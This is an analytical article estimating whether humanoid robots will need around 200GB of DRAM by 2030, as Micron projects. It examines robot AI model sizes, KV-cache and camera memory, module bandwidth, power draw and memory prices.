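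Micron's financial interest in the claim doesn't make it false, but it is a reason to check the evidence, as with a drug company's trial of its own product. Micron would lose a great deal of money if it built factories for robots that never arrived, so it has good reason to get its internal forecasts right. It has less reason to be careful in public, because talking about robots costs it almost nothing. Mark Murphy, its chief financial officer, justified the factory spending by long-term contracts and the time it takes to build a factory, so the spending is not evidence that Micron believes its robot forecast.

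The doubters also have commercial interests. Brooks's company sells wheeled warehouse robots, and he says investors have asked him why he bothers when humanoids are about to take over. Hurst's criticism of current training methods is more striking because his company needs customers to believe in humanoids.

Micron's record of forecasting memory in cars would be a better guide than its motives. Checking that record would require an old forecast of how much DRAM the average car would have by a given year, to compare with the 16GB that Micron reported in March. Its two L4 figures from 2026 can't be used for this because neither was a prediction about the average car.

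The 16GB figure does show that the best-equipped machines are a poor guide to how much memory ordinary ones have. By Micron's March numbers, an L4 car needs almost 19 times as much DRAM as the average car has. If one in 18 new cars were an L4 model with 300GB and the rest had 16GB, the average would be only about 32GB.

The same could happen with humanoids. Counterpoint puts today's average at 19GB. If one humanoid in nine had 200GB in 2030 and the others stayed at 19GB, the average would be 39GB, which is what Counterpoint predicts. Micron could then be right about the most capable robots even if most humanoids had about a tenth as much memory.

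## How much memory a robot's software needs

Whether a capable humanoid would use 200GB of DRAM depends mainly on the size of its AI model and how much recent history the model keeps in memory. The rest of the software, from the operating system to the program that keeps the robot upright, should fit in about 15GB. Developers have published enough about their robot models to roughly estimate how much memory they need.

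### Model weights

A neural network's parameters, also called weights, are the numbers it learns during training. All of them normally have to be in DRAM while the model runs, and the space they need is easy to work out:

weights in GB = billions of parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers usually publish models with 16 bits, or two bytes, for each parameter, so a model with 7 billion parameters takes 14GB of memory. Quantization rounds the parameters so that each takes fewer bits. The same model takes 7GB at 8 bits and about 3.5GB at 4 bits, plus a little for the scale factors stored with them. A model with 100 billion parameters takes 200GB at 16 bits, 100GB at 8 and about 50GB at 4.

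A parameter count alone can't show whether a robot needs 200GB, because memory use also depends on how many bits store each parameter. Rounding too coarsely makes a model less accurate, but chipmakers now design for low precision. Nvidia says its Jetson Thor computer for robots can calculate directly with 4-bit numbers and switch between 4 and 8 bits. At today's memory prices, a robot maker has good reason to try 4 bits before paying for twice as much DRAM to use 8.

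Developers can also shrink a model more drastically. Multiverse Computing cut π0.5, an earlier model from the startup Physical Intelligence, by 60%, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI*. The original ran out of memory on a small Jetson computer with 8GB, but the reduced version ran on it. The reduced version also scored 30.8% on a public benchmark, compared with 20.5% for the original. Removing parameters doesn't normally improve a model's performance, so the higher score probably comes from extra training during the process. Still, the original was clearly larger than those tasks required.

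Humanoid makers could use savings like this to add features or to build robots with less memory. Nvidia gives the example of NoTraffic, which makes smart traffic systems and cut its software's memory use by 30%, making room for more AI features on the same computer. GROOVE X, which makes a companion robot called LOVOT, used its savings to fit its software on computers with less memory.

### The models that robots run now

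Most new robot software centers on a vision-language-action model. Physical Intelligence's π0.7, from April 2026, is a good example because the company has described it in detail (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026). It combines a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model, which learned from images and text, with an 860-million-parameter "action expert" that produces the movements. Together they have about 5 billion parameters, which take up about 10GB of memory at 16 bits per parameter.

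π0.7 can also use two helper models. A planner of about the same size breaks a job such as cleaning the kitchen into steps, and a 14-billion-parameter image model draws what the scene should look like a few seconds later. With the image model at 8 bits, as Physical Intelligence mostly runs it, and the others at 16, the weights of all three would take about 34GB.

Figure's *Helix* describes software of the same name that runs entirely on the company's humanoid robots. It uses a 7-billion-parameter model to interpret the scene seven to nine times a second and an 80-million-parameter model to direct the robot's upper body 200 times a second. At 16 bits per parameter, the two models' weights take up just over 14GB, divided between two low-power processors.

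Its successor, Helix 02, adds a third network for balance and coordination, which sends commands to the joints 1,000 times a second. That network has only 10 million parameters and replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code, according to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*. Figure did not give sizes for the two larger networks. Using all three networks, a robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in a single four-minute run of 61 actions.

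Nvidia's GR00T models started even smaller. Nvidia's *GR00T-N1-2B* lists 2.19 billion parameters at 16 bits for the 2025 version, or 4.4GB. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) used a later version, N1.6, with 3 billion parameters. In November Nvidia introduced GR00T 2, which predicts both how the robot should move and what its cameras will see next. A lighter version, GR00T 2 Turbo, runs on the Jetson Thor inside a Unitree G1 humanoid, as 易玉琴 (2026) reported in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*. Nvidia's *Jetson Thor* lists 128GB of memory for that computer, so the Turbo model and everything else on the G1's main computer must fit within that.

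The full GR00T 2 is probably not very large either. Nvidia adapted it to new tasks in about 30 minutes on a single RTX 5090, a graphics card with 32GB of memory. Even light retraining normally requires all the weights to be in memory, so if each weight takes 16 bits, the model should have fewer than 16 billion of them.

Google DeepMind's current model is Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Parada (2026) calls the company's most capable vision-language-action model. Google doesn't normally disclose its Gemini models' parameter counts, so this one can't be used to estimate how much memory a robot needs.

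*ScaleVLA* (2026) describes the clearest exception to these small models, a research robot model with 552 billion parameters, nearly 80 times as many as Helix. It runs on four of Nvidia's H200 data-center processors, which have 564GB of memory in total. At 16 bits each, the weights would take 1,104GB, so most of them must have been stored at 8 bits or fewer.

| Model | Parameters | Weights at 16 bits | Speed | Computer |
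|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helix (2025) | 7.08 billion | 14GB | 7–9 scene updates and 200 commands a second | two processors on the robot |
| π0.7 (April 2026) | 5 billion | 10GB | 38–127 milliseconds per prediction | one data-center processor |
| GR00T 2 Turbo (November 2026) | not given | not given | about 124 milliseconds per prediction | Jetson Thor on the robot |
| ScaleVLA (November 2026) | 552 billion | 1,104GB | 216 milliseconds per prediction | four data-center processors |

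ScaleVLA is a mixture-of-experts model. Its parameters form many groups, called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each piece of input. This reduces the calculation, but the computer still has to hold every expert in memory because it may need any of them next. On RoboCasa, a set of simulated household tasks, ScaleVLA took 216 milliseconds per prediction, less than twice the 115 milliseconds of a model with 2 billion parameters.

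This design is the best technical reason to expect robots to need much more memory. It lets a developer add a lot of knowledge without slowing the robot down in proportion, but it requires more DRAM. Even at 4 bits each, ScaleVLA's weights would take 276GB.

Even a model that controls only a robot's hands could use a quarter of 200GB. *Startup Releases 50-Billion-Parameter Physical General Foundation Model For Instant Robot Intelligence* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that in October a little-known lab called Nature Will released Natura-1, a hand-control model that has 50 billion parameters and updates its commands every 100 milliseconds. At 8 bits per parameter, it would take 50GB, and any other models for walking or planning would need additional memory.

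### Whether larger models make better robots

Robot makers will pay for large models only if those models do better work. The best evidence that they might comes from general-purpose models not built for robots. In a study Nvidia published in October, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 74.8% of the simulated tasks in the RoboLab-120 benchmark, more than several specialized robot models did, 易玉琴 reports. It took an average of 18.56 seconds to choose each action. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on 42 simulated two-armed tasks, up from 27.6% for the previous version.

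These models run in data centers, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is likely to put one in a robot. But the models' results suggest that broad knowledge helps a robot act, which is the main argument for giving humanoids a large model.

A reasoning model can also help without controlling the arms. Nvidia had robots assemble three kinds of toy, with 100 attempts at each. With GR00T 2 alone, they succeeded 71 to 84 times, depending on the toy. When a reasoning model also planned the work, checked progress and dealt with problems such as dropped parts, they succeeded 97 or 98 times. For the toy with the most failures, that is a drop from 29 failures to 2 or 3, which could decide whether a robot is worth buying. The experiment doesn't show how large the reasoning model has to be, or whether it has to run on the robot.

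Small models can match very large ones at narrower jobs. In *GroundingPI*, Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) built a 4-billion-parameter model that finds and points to objects in images, including objects that are tiny or in clutter. It averaged 73.68% on 34 benchmarks, slightly ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 71.54%, according to Le Fil Robotique's *GroundingPI* (2026). At 16 bits per parameter, its weights would take 8GB of memory. A robot with a few specialized models like this might need a large general model only for the unfamiliar parts of a job.

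More training data can also improve a robot without making its model larger. For GR00T N1.7, Nvidia found that going from 1,000 to 20,000 hours of video filmed from a person's point of view more than doubled average task completion. For GR00T 2, more video of this kind raised average progress on 72 real-robot tasks from 50% to 70%. Demonstrations also helped GR00T 2 on 50 tasks that the robot had never done, where it succeeded 40% of the time with no demonstration, 71% after one and 95% after five.

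Five demonstrations took less than three minutes of robot data per task, so a warehouse with 20 known jobs can teach them to a compact model in an afternoon or two. A home robot that gets a new request every hour can't rely on someone to demonstrate each one, so it would benefit far more from a large model, which needs more memory.

### The KV cache

Vision-language-action models are mostly transformers, the type of network behind chatbots. A transformer divides its input into tokens, which can be fragments of words or pieces of an image. For every token it computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, at each of its layers, and it saves them so that it doesn't have to process the same input again. This saved material is the KV cache, and it grows with every token in the model's context:

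bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

The 2 stands for the key and the value. Key-value heads are the separate sets of keys and values that each layer keeps, and the head size is how many numbers each key or value contains. A fairly large model might have 48 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head size of 128. With two bytes per number, each token takes 2 × 48 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 196,608 bytes, or about 0.2MB. A context of 100,000 tokens takes about 20GB.

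A whole novel is 100,000 tokens of text, much more than a robot needs for its instructions. Video reaches that total quickly. If a model turns each image into 256 tokens and keeps one image a second from each of four cameras, it adds 1,024 tokens every second and reaches 100,000 in less than two minutes. An hour of video would take 3.7 million tokens and about 725GB of memory.

A robot that remembered the last hour in this way would need far more memory than Micron projects, but developers have found ways to remember that use less memory. π0.7 takes in up to six past images from each camera, one second apart, and compresses them into the same number of tokens as a single image, so its cache doesn't grow with the length of the history. In tests that required the robot to remember earlier events, Ai and colleagues found that π0.7 did as well as or better than older models trained specially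 for those tasks.

With only six seconds of memory, a robot can't recall where it saw the car keys this morning. For longer jobs, π0.7's planner reads a list of the steps it has already given. Text is a compact way to store such a record. If a robot wrote a 30-token note every ten seconds, an eight-hour shift would produce 86,400 tokens. They would take about 17GB in the cache but less than 1MB as ordinary text, which the robot could keep in flash and search when needed.

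A robot's notes leave out whatever its software didn't rate as important at the time. If nobody had mentioned the car keys, the notes might not include them, but stored video would still show them. The robot could keep compressed video in flash and search it later, but that would be slow, and a model with the whole hour in its context could make connections that a search would miss. Long video memory has that advantage, though it's hard to say how often a robot at work would need it.

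Docca (2026) reports in *Practice Makes Precise* that Nvidia researchers' RoboTTT system gives a robot model a visual context about 1,000 times longer than in the best earlier systems. The "TTT" probably stands for test-time training, in which a model stores its past in a fixed number of weights that it updates as it works. If so, the model's memory use would stay about the same however long it ran, and even robots with long memories might not need a large cache.

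### Cameras, maps and the rest of the software

Raw camera images take up a lot of memory, but only briefly. A full-HD image has 1,920 × 1,080 pixels with three bytes each, or about 6.2MB. Eight such cameras at 30 frames a second produce about 1.5GB a second, so a ten-second buffer takes 15GB. Avnet's estimate of hundreds of megabytes a second for all of a robot's sensors implies fewer cameras or smaller images.

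Eight full-HD cameras would be generous for a humanoid. Nvidia's reference design for researchers has stereo cameras and wrist cameras, according to Pulse 2.0's *NVIDIA Reveals Open Humanoid Robot Platform for Academic Research*, and Figure uses cameras in the head and palms. The models also shrink the images. π0.7 reduces each one to 448 × 448 pixels, or 0.6MB, so six past images from each of four cameras take up about 14MB. One second of raw video in DRAM is plenty for normal operation, and there is little reason to keep ten seconds except to have a full-quality record of an accident.

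A map of the robot's surroundings is also fairly small. A floor measuring 50 by 20 meters with a three-meter ceiling encloses 3,000 cubic meters. Dividing that space into cubes five centimeters wide gives 24 million cubes, and at eight bytes each the map takes 192MB. With two-centimeter cubes it takes 3GB, and a map that skips empty air would be much smaller. The robot also has to store its current task, where it put things and what people have told it, but most of this is text, which takes little memory.

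The networks that control fast movement add little to the total. At 16 bits per parameter, Helix 02's balance controller takes 20MB, about one ten-thousandth of 200GB, and the original Helix's 80-million-parameter network takes 160MB. The operating system, drivers and communication software might take 3 or 4GB. The model's intermediate results could take another 2GB for a compact model and several more for a large one.

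Spare copies of a robot's software can add almost no memory or double the total, depending on what the robot has to do after a failure. If it only has to put down its load and squat, as Agility's new Digit does, a second copy of a small controller is enough. But if it has to keep working, it needs a second computer with its own copy of every model.

A maker might also want enough DRAM to hold two versions of a model, so that the robot can switch to an update without stopping. But humanoids have to charge every few hours anyway, and could load the new version from flash while plugged in.

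### What has to run on the robot

The small neural networks that keep a robot balanced have to run on the robot, because a wireless connection can't reliably deliver answers fast enough. A controller that sends 1,000 commands a second has one millisecond for each, and one that sends 200 has five. Published measurements suggest that some fine manipulation is possible even with the delay of sending data to the cloud, although Gasgoo wrote in June that the delay rules it out.

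The larger models have more time because they plan several movements at once. Each prediction from π0.7 contains 50 movements, or one second of motion at the usual 50 commands a second. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of them before switching to a new plan, which the model computes while the robot is still moving. Physical Intelligence trained π0.7 with simulated delays of up to 240 milliseconds so that the robot would keep moving smoothly when a plan was late.

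The calculation takes 38 milliseconds in the simplest version and up to 127 when it includes past images and pictures of the goal. That leaves at least 113 milliseconds for sending data over the network, which is ample for a server in the same building and often enough for a data center in the same region. Physical Intelligence ran π0.7 on an H100, a data-center processor, to control a pair of industrial arms that folded shirts successfully 80% of the time. Expert operators using remote control succeeded about as often, even though the model had never seen that type of robot fold anything.

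Larger models on a server take longer but can still be usable. When ScaleVLA controlled a real robot plugging in a charger, the median round trip took 384 milliseconds. That is more than π0.7 could tolerate, so a robot would have to pause between movements or use a model trained for longer delays. Running a model on the robot also causes a delay. GR00T 2 Turbo takes 124 milliseconds on Jetson Thor, more than half the time ScaleVLA took on RoboCasa with four H200s.

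Planning can take even longer. The image model that helps π0.7 takes 1.25 seconds on four H100s to generate new goal images, and the robot keeps moving in the meantime. The robot needs new images only every four seconds, or when it starts a new step. GPT-6 Astra's 18.56 seconds would be too long between arm movements, but acceptable for a decision made every few minutes.

Some developers already sell their models as remote services. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced in October that robot companies could upload their data, have a model adapted to their robots and run it on the startup's servers. Google DeepMind offers developers online access to Gemini Robotics ER 2, its reasoning model for robots, according to iClarified's *Google DeepMind Launches Gemini Robotics ER 2 With Multi-Robot Collaboration* (2026). Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini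 Robotics ER 2*, say it can interpret video, use software tools and coordinate several robots. A company that sells access to its models also has a commercial reason to keep them on its own servers, where it can update them at any time and customers can't copy them.

If the connection to the server fails, a robot with π0.7's design has at most one second of planned movement left, so it needs at least a small model on board that can stop it safely. A compact model such as Helix could finish a familiar job. Only a robot that has to keep doing unfamiliar work while offline needs its large reasoning model on board. These robots are a much smaller group than all humanoids, and could include machines at disaster sites, on farms with poor coverage or in homes whose owners don't want video to leave the house.

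### Three memory budgets

The budgets below combine these figures. The compact robot has a model the size of Helix and a context of 5,000 tokens. The second robot uses the same model for movement and adds a reasoning model with 100 billion parameters at 8 bits and a context of 100,000 tokens. The third also keeps an hour of video in its context, with one image from each of four cameras every ten seconds. It holds ten seconds of raw video from eight cameras instead of one. All three budgets use 0.2MB per token for the KV cache, which is probably too high for the compact model.

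| Item | Compact robot | With a large reasoning model | With long video memory too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement model, 7 billion parameters at 16 bits | 14GB | 14GB | 14GB |
| Reasoning model, 100 billion parameters at 8 bits | none | 100GB | 100GB |
| KV cache | 1GB | 21GB | 93GB |
| Camera buffers | 1.5GB | 1.5GB | 15GB |
| Maps and task memory | 1GB | 3GB | 3GB |
| Fast controllers, with a spare for balance | 0.2GB | 0.2GB | 0.2GB |
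| Operating system and working space | 6GB | 10GB | 10GB |
| **Total** | **about 24GB** | **about 150GB** | **about 235GB** |

The compact robot's 24GB is close to Counterpoint's average of 19GB for humanoids in 2026. The 39GB that Counterpoint projects for 2030 is 15GB more than the compact robot has, enough to double the size of the movement model at 16 bits or quadruple it at 8 bits. It would still not be enough to run a large reasoning model on board.

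The robot with the reasoning model needs less than 200GB, but it would no longer fit on a 128GB Jetson Thor. Storing the reasoning model's weights at 4 bits would reduce the total to about 100GB, which would fit. Everything except those weights takes about 50GB, so the total passes 200GB when the weights take more than 150GB. A model that large has more than 150 billion parameters at 8 bits, or more than 300 billion at 4 bits. ScaleVLA is already larger than that, but it runs on a server.

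A full backup could also push the total past 200GB. A second copy of the 100-billion-parameter model raises the requirement from 150GB to 250GB, and a complete second computer raises it to 300GB. The same backup for the compact robot would bring its total to only 48GB.

Long video memory brings the last robot's total to 235GB, only 35GB above Micron's 200GB figure. Storing the KV cache at 8 bits instead of 16 would alone reduce the total to about 189GB, and storing the reasoning model at 4 bits would alone reduce it to about 185GB. With both changes, the robot would need about 139GB. Keeping an image every 30 seconds instead of every ten would save another 24GB. Keeping two hours of video instead of one would raise the original total to more than 300GB.

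All the totals above 200GB apply only if the robot runs its large reasoning model on board. If the model runs on a server, the server holds its weights and cache, and even the robot with an hour of video in the model's context needs less than 40GB. A humanoid would therefore need 200GB only if its maker wanted it to handle unfamiliar work without a connection and chose at least one of a model well above 100 billion parameters, a full backup, or an hour of video in the model's context.

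## Whether bandwidth, power and price allow 200GB in a robot

A maker could put more than 200GB of DRAM in a humanoid today by fitting two of Nvidia's largest robot computers, which have 128GB each. It is harder for the processor to read that much memory fast enough to keep up with the robot's work, and for the maker to pay for it now that low-power DRAM costs about four times what it did in early 2025. Power is a smaller problem than speed or price.

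### The computers in today's robots

Many humanoid makers build on Jetson, Nvidia's line of small computers for robots. Nvidia (2025) named Agility, Boston Dynamics and Figure among the early adopters of the newest generation, Jetson Thor. 1X, maker of the home robot NEO, also builds on it. Nvidia sells these computers as modules, which are circuit boards that include the processor and memory, so a robot maker's choice of module determines the amount of DRAM.

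The table's figures for Orin, the previous generation, come from heise online's *Nvidia's Jetson AGX Thor costs 3499 US dollars as a dev kit*. Those for the two larger Thor modules come from CNX Software's *$3499 NVIDIA Jetson AGX Thor Developer Kit features 2070 TOPS* (2025). Nvidia announced the two smaller Thor modules in July 2026 and plans to sell them from early 2027. The T2000's power rating comes from Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA launches Jetson Thor T3000 and T2000 for humanoid robots*.

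| Module | DRAM | Bandwidth | Power | Time to read all its DRAM once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGX Orin, largest version | 64GB | 205GB/s | 15–60W | 0.31 seconds |
| Thor T5000 | 128GB | 273GB/s | 40–130W | 0.47 seconds |
| Thor T4000 | 64GB | 273GB/s | 40–75W | 0.23 seconds |
| Thor T3000 | 32GB | 273GB/s | about half the T5000's | 0.12 seconds |
| Thor T2000 | 16GB | not given | 40W | not given |

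Nvidia doubled the maximum memory between Orin, which went on sale in 2022, and Thor, which followed in 2025, but raised the bandwidth by only a third. Thor's T5000 module therefore takes longer than the old module to read its full memory. If Nvidia doubles the maximum again after another three years, a 256GB module would arrive around 2028, in time for the best-equipped robots of 2030. That is a guess from two data points, and the modules Nvidia announced in 2026 were all smaller.

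Humanoid makers rarely publish how much DRAM their robots have, so the choice of module is usually the best clue, but a company on Nvidia's list could be using any of Nvidia's modules. Tesla designs its own processors and can choose how much memory to include. Outside robotics, chips that use LPDDR already support well over 200GB. In 2025 Apple sold a desktop computer with up to 512GB of memory and a bandwidth of 819GB a second. The memory itself therefore doesn't rule out a 200GB robot, but Apple's computer runs on mains power and cost about as much as a cheap humanoid.

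### How bandwidth limits a large model

Thor's processor and memory exchange 256 bits at a time, about 8.5 billion times a second, which comes to 273GB a second. For each pass through an ordinary "dense" model, the processor has to read every weight. That gives a hard limit:

passes per second ≤ bandwidth ÷ gigabytes read in each pass

A model with 7GB of weights can make at most 39 passes a second on Thor. For a model with 14GB, the size of Figure's original Helix at 16 bits, the limit is about 20, more than the seven to nine scene updates a second that Helix needs. With 100GB of weights the limit is 2.7 passes a second, and with 150GB it is 1.8.

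Whether 1.8 passes a second is too slow depends on what the model produces. A model that plans a full second of movement in each pass could just about keep the robot moving, but each plan would arrive more than half a second late, and Physical Intelligence trained π0.7 to handle delays of only 240 milliseconds. A model that reasons in words would take much longer, because it normally needs one pass for every token. At 1.8 tokens a second, a 30-token instruction would take more than 16 seconds, and 500 tokens of reasoning before the model chooses an action would take more than four and a half minutes.

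The processor also has to read the KV cache, which stores the model's intermediate results for its current context. In the budget for a robot with a large reasoning model, reading a 21GB cache along with 100GB of weights lowers the limit from 2.7 passes a second to 2.3. In the budget with an hour of video, the cache is 93GB and the limit falls to 1.4. Actual speeds are lower still, because no program uses all of a chip's bandwidth and the robot's other software needs some of it.

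Developers can partly work around the bandwidth limit. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next several tokens and the large model checks them in a single pass, which yields several tokens if the predictions are correct. Processing a prompt is also faster per token than generating an answer, because the processor can handle many input tokens each time it reads the weights. Neither would make a 150GB dense model fast enough to guide a robot's hand.

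A comparison of two Nvidia modules suggests how much bandwidth matters. The T3000 can perform 865 trillion operations a second and has 32GB of memory, against 2,070 trillion and 128GB for the T5000. Yet Nvidia says they perform similarly when running language models and vision-language-action models, probably because they have the same bandwidth. The T5000's extra 96GB doesn't speed up a model that fits in 32GB.

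ScaleVLA, the research robot model with 552 billion parameters, needed four H200 data-center processors. Each reads 4,800GB a second, which gives the four together about 70 times the bandwidth of a Thor module. The model's speed on them, 216 milliseconds per prediction, therefore doesn't show how fast such a model would run inside a robot, even one with enough DRAM to hold it.

### Large models that read less

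A mixture-of-experts model avoids much of the problem because it reads only some of its weights for each token. JetsonHacks' *August 2026 Newsletter* (2026) describes Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a model of this kind that already runs on Thor. It has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. At 4 bits per parameter, it takes up 15GB of DRAM and reads 1.5GB per token, which limits it to about 180 tokens a second, compared with 18 tokens a second for a dense model of the same size.

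The same design would suit a robot with 200GB. A model with 300 billion parameters that uses 30 billion of them at a time would take up 150GB at 4 bits per parameter and read 15GB per token. It could generate up to 18 tokens a second, or a 30-token instruction in under two seconds. This is the most convincing way to use 200GB on a single Thor-class processor, because it gives the robot the knowledge of a very large model at close to the speed of a small one.

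It works less well for images, because an image can take hundreds of tokens and each may use different experts. Processing a new camera frame may therefore require reading most of the model, which takes at least 0.55 seconds for the 150GB example. That could be fast enough for a robot to look around the room occasionally, but not to control its fingers.

Robot developers therefore pair fast reactive models with a slower planner, as Nvidia describes in its technical introduction to Thor. All the models on one module share its bandwidth, though, and the fast ones take a surprisingly large part of it. Suppose a robot runs Helix's 14GB scene model eight times a second, its 160MB upper-body model 200 times and Helix 02's 20MB balance controller 1,000 times:

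14 × 8 + 0.16 × 200 + 0.02 × 1,000 = 164GB a second

That leaves 109GB a second of memory bandwidth for the planner. A dense planner with 100GB of weights could generate about one token a second, so a short instruction would take half a minute. A mixture-of-experts planner of the same size that reads a tenth of its weights for each token could generate about 11 tokens a second and finish the instruction in three seconds. The smallest controller might fit in the processor's own cache, which would free a little more bandwidth.

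A maker can also buy more bandwidth. Two T5000s would give the planner its own 273GB a second, and Figure already divides Helix between two processors. A single chip with a wider connection to its memory, like Apple's, would also provide more bandwidth, but it would need a larger processor and more wiring. Micron's planned "edge inference memory" for robots is also meant to supply data faster. If it succeeds, it would make 200GB more useful, so bandwidth is less likely to limit robots in 2030 than it is now.

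### Power and battery life

DRAM uses power to refresh its contents, which it must do many times a second to avoid losing them, and to move data to the processor. Refresh power is proportional to capacity, while the power for moving data is proportional to how much data the processor reads per second. Adding memory to a robot therefore raises only the refresh power, unless the processor also reads faster.

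200GB of LPDDR would draw roughly 15W when read at Thor's full 273GB a second. About 4W of that is idle power, assuming 20 milliwatts per gigabyte, and about 11W goes to moving data, assuming 5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per bit. The 11W would be the same with 32GB read at the same speed.

A humanoid uses far more than that to move. The Optimus prototype that Tesla showed in 2022 had a 2.3 kilowatt-hour battery. If a battery of that size lasts two to four hours, as is usual for humanoids today, the whole robot draws between 575 and 1,150W on average. Going from 32GB to 200GB would add about 3W and shorten a four-hour charge by less than two minutes.

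The processor affects running time much more than the memory does. Replacing a T5000 running at its full 130W with a module that drew half as much would let the same robot run for about half an hour longer. Adding a second T5000 at full power would cut its running time from four hours to about three and a quarter. So a robot maker has little reason to worry about the power that 200GB of DRAM needs, but the larger or second processor that would use that memory is a real concern. Heat is also a concern, because DRAM has to refresh more often when it gets hot and a humanoid's torso leaves little room for cooling.

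### What 200GB costs

Phone makers buy the same kind of memory as robot makers, in much larger quantities, so the prices they pay are the best available guide. Saleem, in *Apple Is In For A Sticker Shock In Q3*, reports an estimate by the research firm Sigmaintell that the price of a 12GB LPDDR5X chip rose from $77.10 in the first quarter of 2026 to $145.90, or $12.16 per gigabyte, in the second. TechInsights, another research firm, put Apple's price at about $145 a chip.

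TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Price 3Q26* (2026) projected that contract prices for phone memory would rise a further 8 to 13% in the third quarter. TrendForce (2026) expected them to be flat or slightly higher in the fourth. These forecasts put LPDDR5X at about $13 to $14 per gigabyte in late 2026, and 200GB at about $2,700.

The research firm SemiAnalysis reported that prices had tripled to around $10 per gigabyte by the spring of 2026, which implies that 200GB would have cost about $670 in early 2025. Some buyers may now pay much more than $2,700 for that amount. Saleem's *Mobile DRAM Prices Expected To Increase By ~100% Quarter-Over-Quarter* reports that long-term agreements for phone memory have gone as high as $21 per gigabyte, or $4,200 for 200GB.

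The table compares $2,700 with the prices of humanoid robots. The first three are launch prices, and the cheapest versions often have much weaker computers than Thor.

| Humanoid | Price or cost | 200GB of DRAM as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Unitree R1 (2025) | $5,900 | 46% |
| Unitree G1 (2024) | $16,000 | 17% |
| 1X NEO (2025) | $20,000 | 14% |
| Industrial humanoid, Blake's estimate of the cost to make one | $30,000–150,000 | 2–9% |
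| Agility's fifth-generation Digit | $300,000 in fees over three years | 1% |

200GB of DRAM is a noticeable but not prohibitive expense for an industrial humanoid. It would be one of the most expensive parts in the cheap humanoids that could sell in the largest numbers, and would equal 14% of the $20,000 that Elon Musk has suggested Optimus could cost.

Robot makers who buy complete modules probably pay more than the chips alone would suggest. Nvidia launched its Jetson Thor developer kit, which has 128GB, at $3,499. Notebookcheck reported that Nvidia raised prices across the Jetson line in July 2026 without giving a reason, and NVIDIA's *Jetson Thor Developer Kit* now lists the kit at $5,499. That $2,000 increase is nearly twice the estimated rise in the cost of 128GB of LPDDR5X, which by the estimates above was about $1,100 between early 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. The kit's flash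 drive has probably become more expensive too, and Nvidia may have increased its margin.

Older memory isn't cheaper. TrendForce's December price page lists a 1GB chip of DDR4, the previous generation of PC memory, at an average of $27.50, about twice the estimate for LPDDR5X. LPDDR4, the low-power version of DDR4, has also become scarce. CNX Software's *NVIDIA phases out several Jetson modules due to high LPDDR4 RAM prices* (2026) reported in April that Nvidia was retiring several older modules early because of the shortage, and that a supplier had stopped letting customers cancel orders for products that used those modules.

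Memory prices could fall a lot before 2030. Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory* puts the operating margin of Micron's automotive and embedded unit at 79%, up from 20% a year earlier. If Micron earned the same margin on $2,700 of robot memory, that memory would cost it less than $600 to make and sell. The price could therefore return to around its 2025 level of $670 once supply catches up with demand, which would be 3% of the price of a $20,000 robot.

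DRAM prices won't fall soon if the forecasters are right. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives a range of price increases for general-purpose DRAM in each quarter of 2027, which compound to a rise of 8 to 31% over the year. If LPDDR prices rose at the same rate, 200GB would cost about $2,900 to $3,500 by the end of 2027. Counterpoint expects smaller rises at first and stable prices from around the middle of the year.

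### How high prices shrink robots' memory

Micron forecasts both a lasting memory shortage and robots with 200GB of memory. The shortage makes those robots less likely because it gives designers a strong reason to use less memory, which they have already started doing.

ServeTheHome noted that before July, Thor modules came with at least 64GB of memory. Nvidia then announced the T3000 and T2000, and said that moving to the T3000 "helps reduce costs amid high memory prices". It also released software agents that look for ways to save memory. The humanoid makers UBTech, from China, and Agile Robots, from Germany, cut their memory use by up to 15GB, which let them replace a 64GB Orin module with a 32GB one.

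At late-2026 prices, 32GB of LPDDR5X costs about $430. A company that builds 10,000 robots would save about $4.3 million by using 32GB less in each one, which would pay for a lot of programming. Nvidia says its agents reduce the work from weeks to days, so even a small maker could recover the cost of the programming.

Models meant to run on robots are also getting smaller. Nvidia's Cosmos 3 models predict how a scene will change and what a robot should do in it. Jon Peddie Research's *Nvidia shrinks Blackwell for mass robotics* lists the two original versions at 32 billion and 8 billion parameters. The version Nvidia added for Jetson has 4 billion, or 8GB of weights at 16 bits, and would fit on a 16GB T2000. At the bottom of the range, the Jetson Orin Nano 2, announced in August, has roughly double its predecessor's AI performance, but The Robot Report lists the same 8GB of memory.

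Robots can also use flash in place of some DRAM. The Thor developer kit has a slot for a solid-state drive that can transfer up to about 15GB a second. That is far too slow to run a model directly from the drive, but a robot could load a different 7GB model in about half a second at best. A humanoid with one model for folding laundry and another for loading the dishwasher would need only one of them in DRAM at a time. Swapping models doesn't help if the robot uses a single large general model.

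These decisions can outlast the shortage. A company that chooses a 32GB module in 2027 may build the same robot until 2029 or 2030, and developers will write models that fit in that memory. Once DRAM gets cheaper, makers could double the memory in their next design, as phone makers have often done. But doubling 32GB or 64GB would give them at most 128GB, which is still well short of 200GB.

Robot makers buy too little DRAM to bring its price down by cutting back. Even phone makers have trouble doing that. TrendForce reports that phone makers have become cautious about buying and that weak consumer demand has eased spot prices, the prices for immediate delivery. It still expects contract prices to stay high because AI is taking up so much of the industry's production capacity.

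### When the cost is worth paying

The best defense of Micron's projection on cost is that a robot doing paid work earns enough to make $2,700 for 200GB of DRAM unimportant. Spread over three years of single shifts, or about 6,000 hours, the memory would cost 45 cents an hour, while a customer pays $50 an hour for Agility's Digit.

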